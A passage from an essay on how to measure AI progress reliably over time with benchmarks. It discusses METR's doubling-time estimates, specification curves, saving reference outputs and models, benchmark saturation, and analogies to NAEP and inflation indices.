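An easier option is to save the agents' finished work. On the Remote Labor Index, people judge files such as videos and floor plans, so future judges could compare an old agent's saved files with a new agent's work on the same project. This would show whether the judges' standards had changed, but it wouldn't help with new projects.

Another option is to choose a few open-weight models and run them on every new test. These models would always be available, but after a few years they would score near zero on any test hard enough for frontier models. A long record would need new reference models to be added before the old ones reached that point, so that both could be scored on the same tests. Each such overlap adds some error, so comparisons between the first and last models would be less certain than comparisons between neighboring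 ones.

### Marking the launch date on the chart

An easy improvement is to draw a vertical line on the chart at the date when the builders settled the tasks, and to fit the models on each side separately. It makes more sense to show the earlier points in a different color than to discard them, as Jorion and Schwarz recommend for hedge funds, because those points are often the only evidence about older models.

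The later points are free from the luck that comes with choosing tasks after seeing results, but there are very few of them at first. After METR published its original trend in March 2025, five new models set records on the same tasks before the January revision. A line through those five alone gives a doubling time of about 164 days, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about three months to more than three and a half years, so five points are too few for a precise estimate.

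Measuring the trend over a longer period would make the estimate much more precise. Suppose a record-setting model comes out every three months, each model's estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.4, and the true pace is three doublings a year. After one year, the 95% margin of error would be about ±1.2 doublings a year, so the doubling time could be from about three to seven months. After two years, the range would narrow to between 3.4 and 4.8 months. But by then the best models may have saturated the test.

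Even a clear difference between the score trends before and after a benchmark's launch wouldn't prove that progress had sped up, since training for the test or adversarial filtering can also make scores rise faster afterward.

### Showing every reasonable analysis

Preregistration commits researchers to one analysis, but others may have good reasons to prefer a different one. The psychologists who ran the Beatles experiment later proposed the specification curve as a solution. The researcher lists every reasonable option for each choice, runs all the valid combinations, and plots the results from lowest to highest. Marks below the plot show which choices produced each result.

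METR's figures are enough for a small example. Two sets of tasks and three start dates give six doubling times.

| Doubling time | Models included | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | Revised |
| 109 days | Since 2024 | Original |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | Revised |
| 165 days | Since 2023 | Original |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | Original |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | Revised, with old estimates for models before 2023 |

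The sorted results fall into pairs by start date, which shows that the start date matters more than the change of tasks. A reader who saw only one of the six figures couldn't know this.

The median of the curve isn't necessarily the best estimate. Adding a separate analysis for every month of 2024 would shorten the median without adding any evidence. The curve also can't include results for tasks that nobody has written.

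Once the scores exist, changing the start date or the shape of the trend line takes a few minutes, but changing the tasks or scaffold means running the models again. Testing a dozen models on two task sets with two scaffolds would require 48 evaluations. At METR's estimate of one to two weeks each, that is one to two years of work for one person, so a thorough specification curve would probably need several organizations to share their results.

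### What no design removes

A test that never changes eventually goes out of date. Haertel notes that NAEP's first math objectives, published in 1970, included calculating with a slide rule. NAEP stopped its long-term science series after 1999, mainly because the questions were seriously outdated. It kept the long-term reading and math series alongside a more modern assessment, and K-12 Dive reports results for 2025. The long-term series and the newer assessment are both careful measurements, but they don't quite agree where they overlap because they test somewhat different skills.

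AI benchmarks have a much shorter life. Models saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier within 14 months, so its builders would have needed to start on a replacement almost immediately to get a good overlap. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that GDPval has no fixed upper limit, because they can replace the human work in the comparison with work from increasingly strong models. But each replacement changes what a 50% win rate means, so someone would have to link the old and new scales.

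The work also changes. Suppose freelancers do 100 kinds of job in 2025, and by 2027 AI can do 40 of them so well that clients stop hiring people for those. A new sample of freelance work would contain only the other 60, and the same AI would score zero on it. If researchers drew a new sample every two years, the chart could show no progress while AI took over more and more work. Keeping the 2025 sample would show the progress but leave out any new kinds of job that people had started to do.

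Economists have this problem when they measure inflation, because the goods people buy change over time. Mazeika and colleagues compare one of their measures, the falling cost of completing a fixed set of projects, to a price index. Statistical agencies regularly update their basket of goods and link the old basket to the new one. Benchmark builders could do the same with jobs, though the result would still depend on how often they updated the set of jobs.

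Finally, developers can train for any benchmark that people care about. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent this, because a developer can hire people from GDPval's 44 occupations or Upwork's categories to write similar ones. If the benchmark is a fair sample of the work we want to know about, the gains from this training are mostly real, and a new sample of tasks from the same frame should confirm them. But developers would then have less reason to work on jobs outside the frame, so the trend could be accurate for the work it samples and still become a worse guide to other work.
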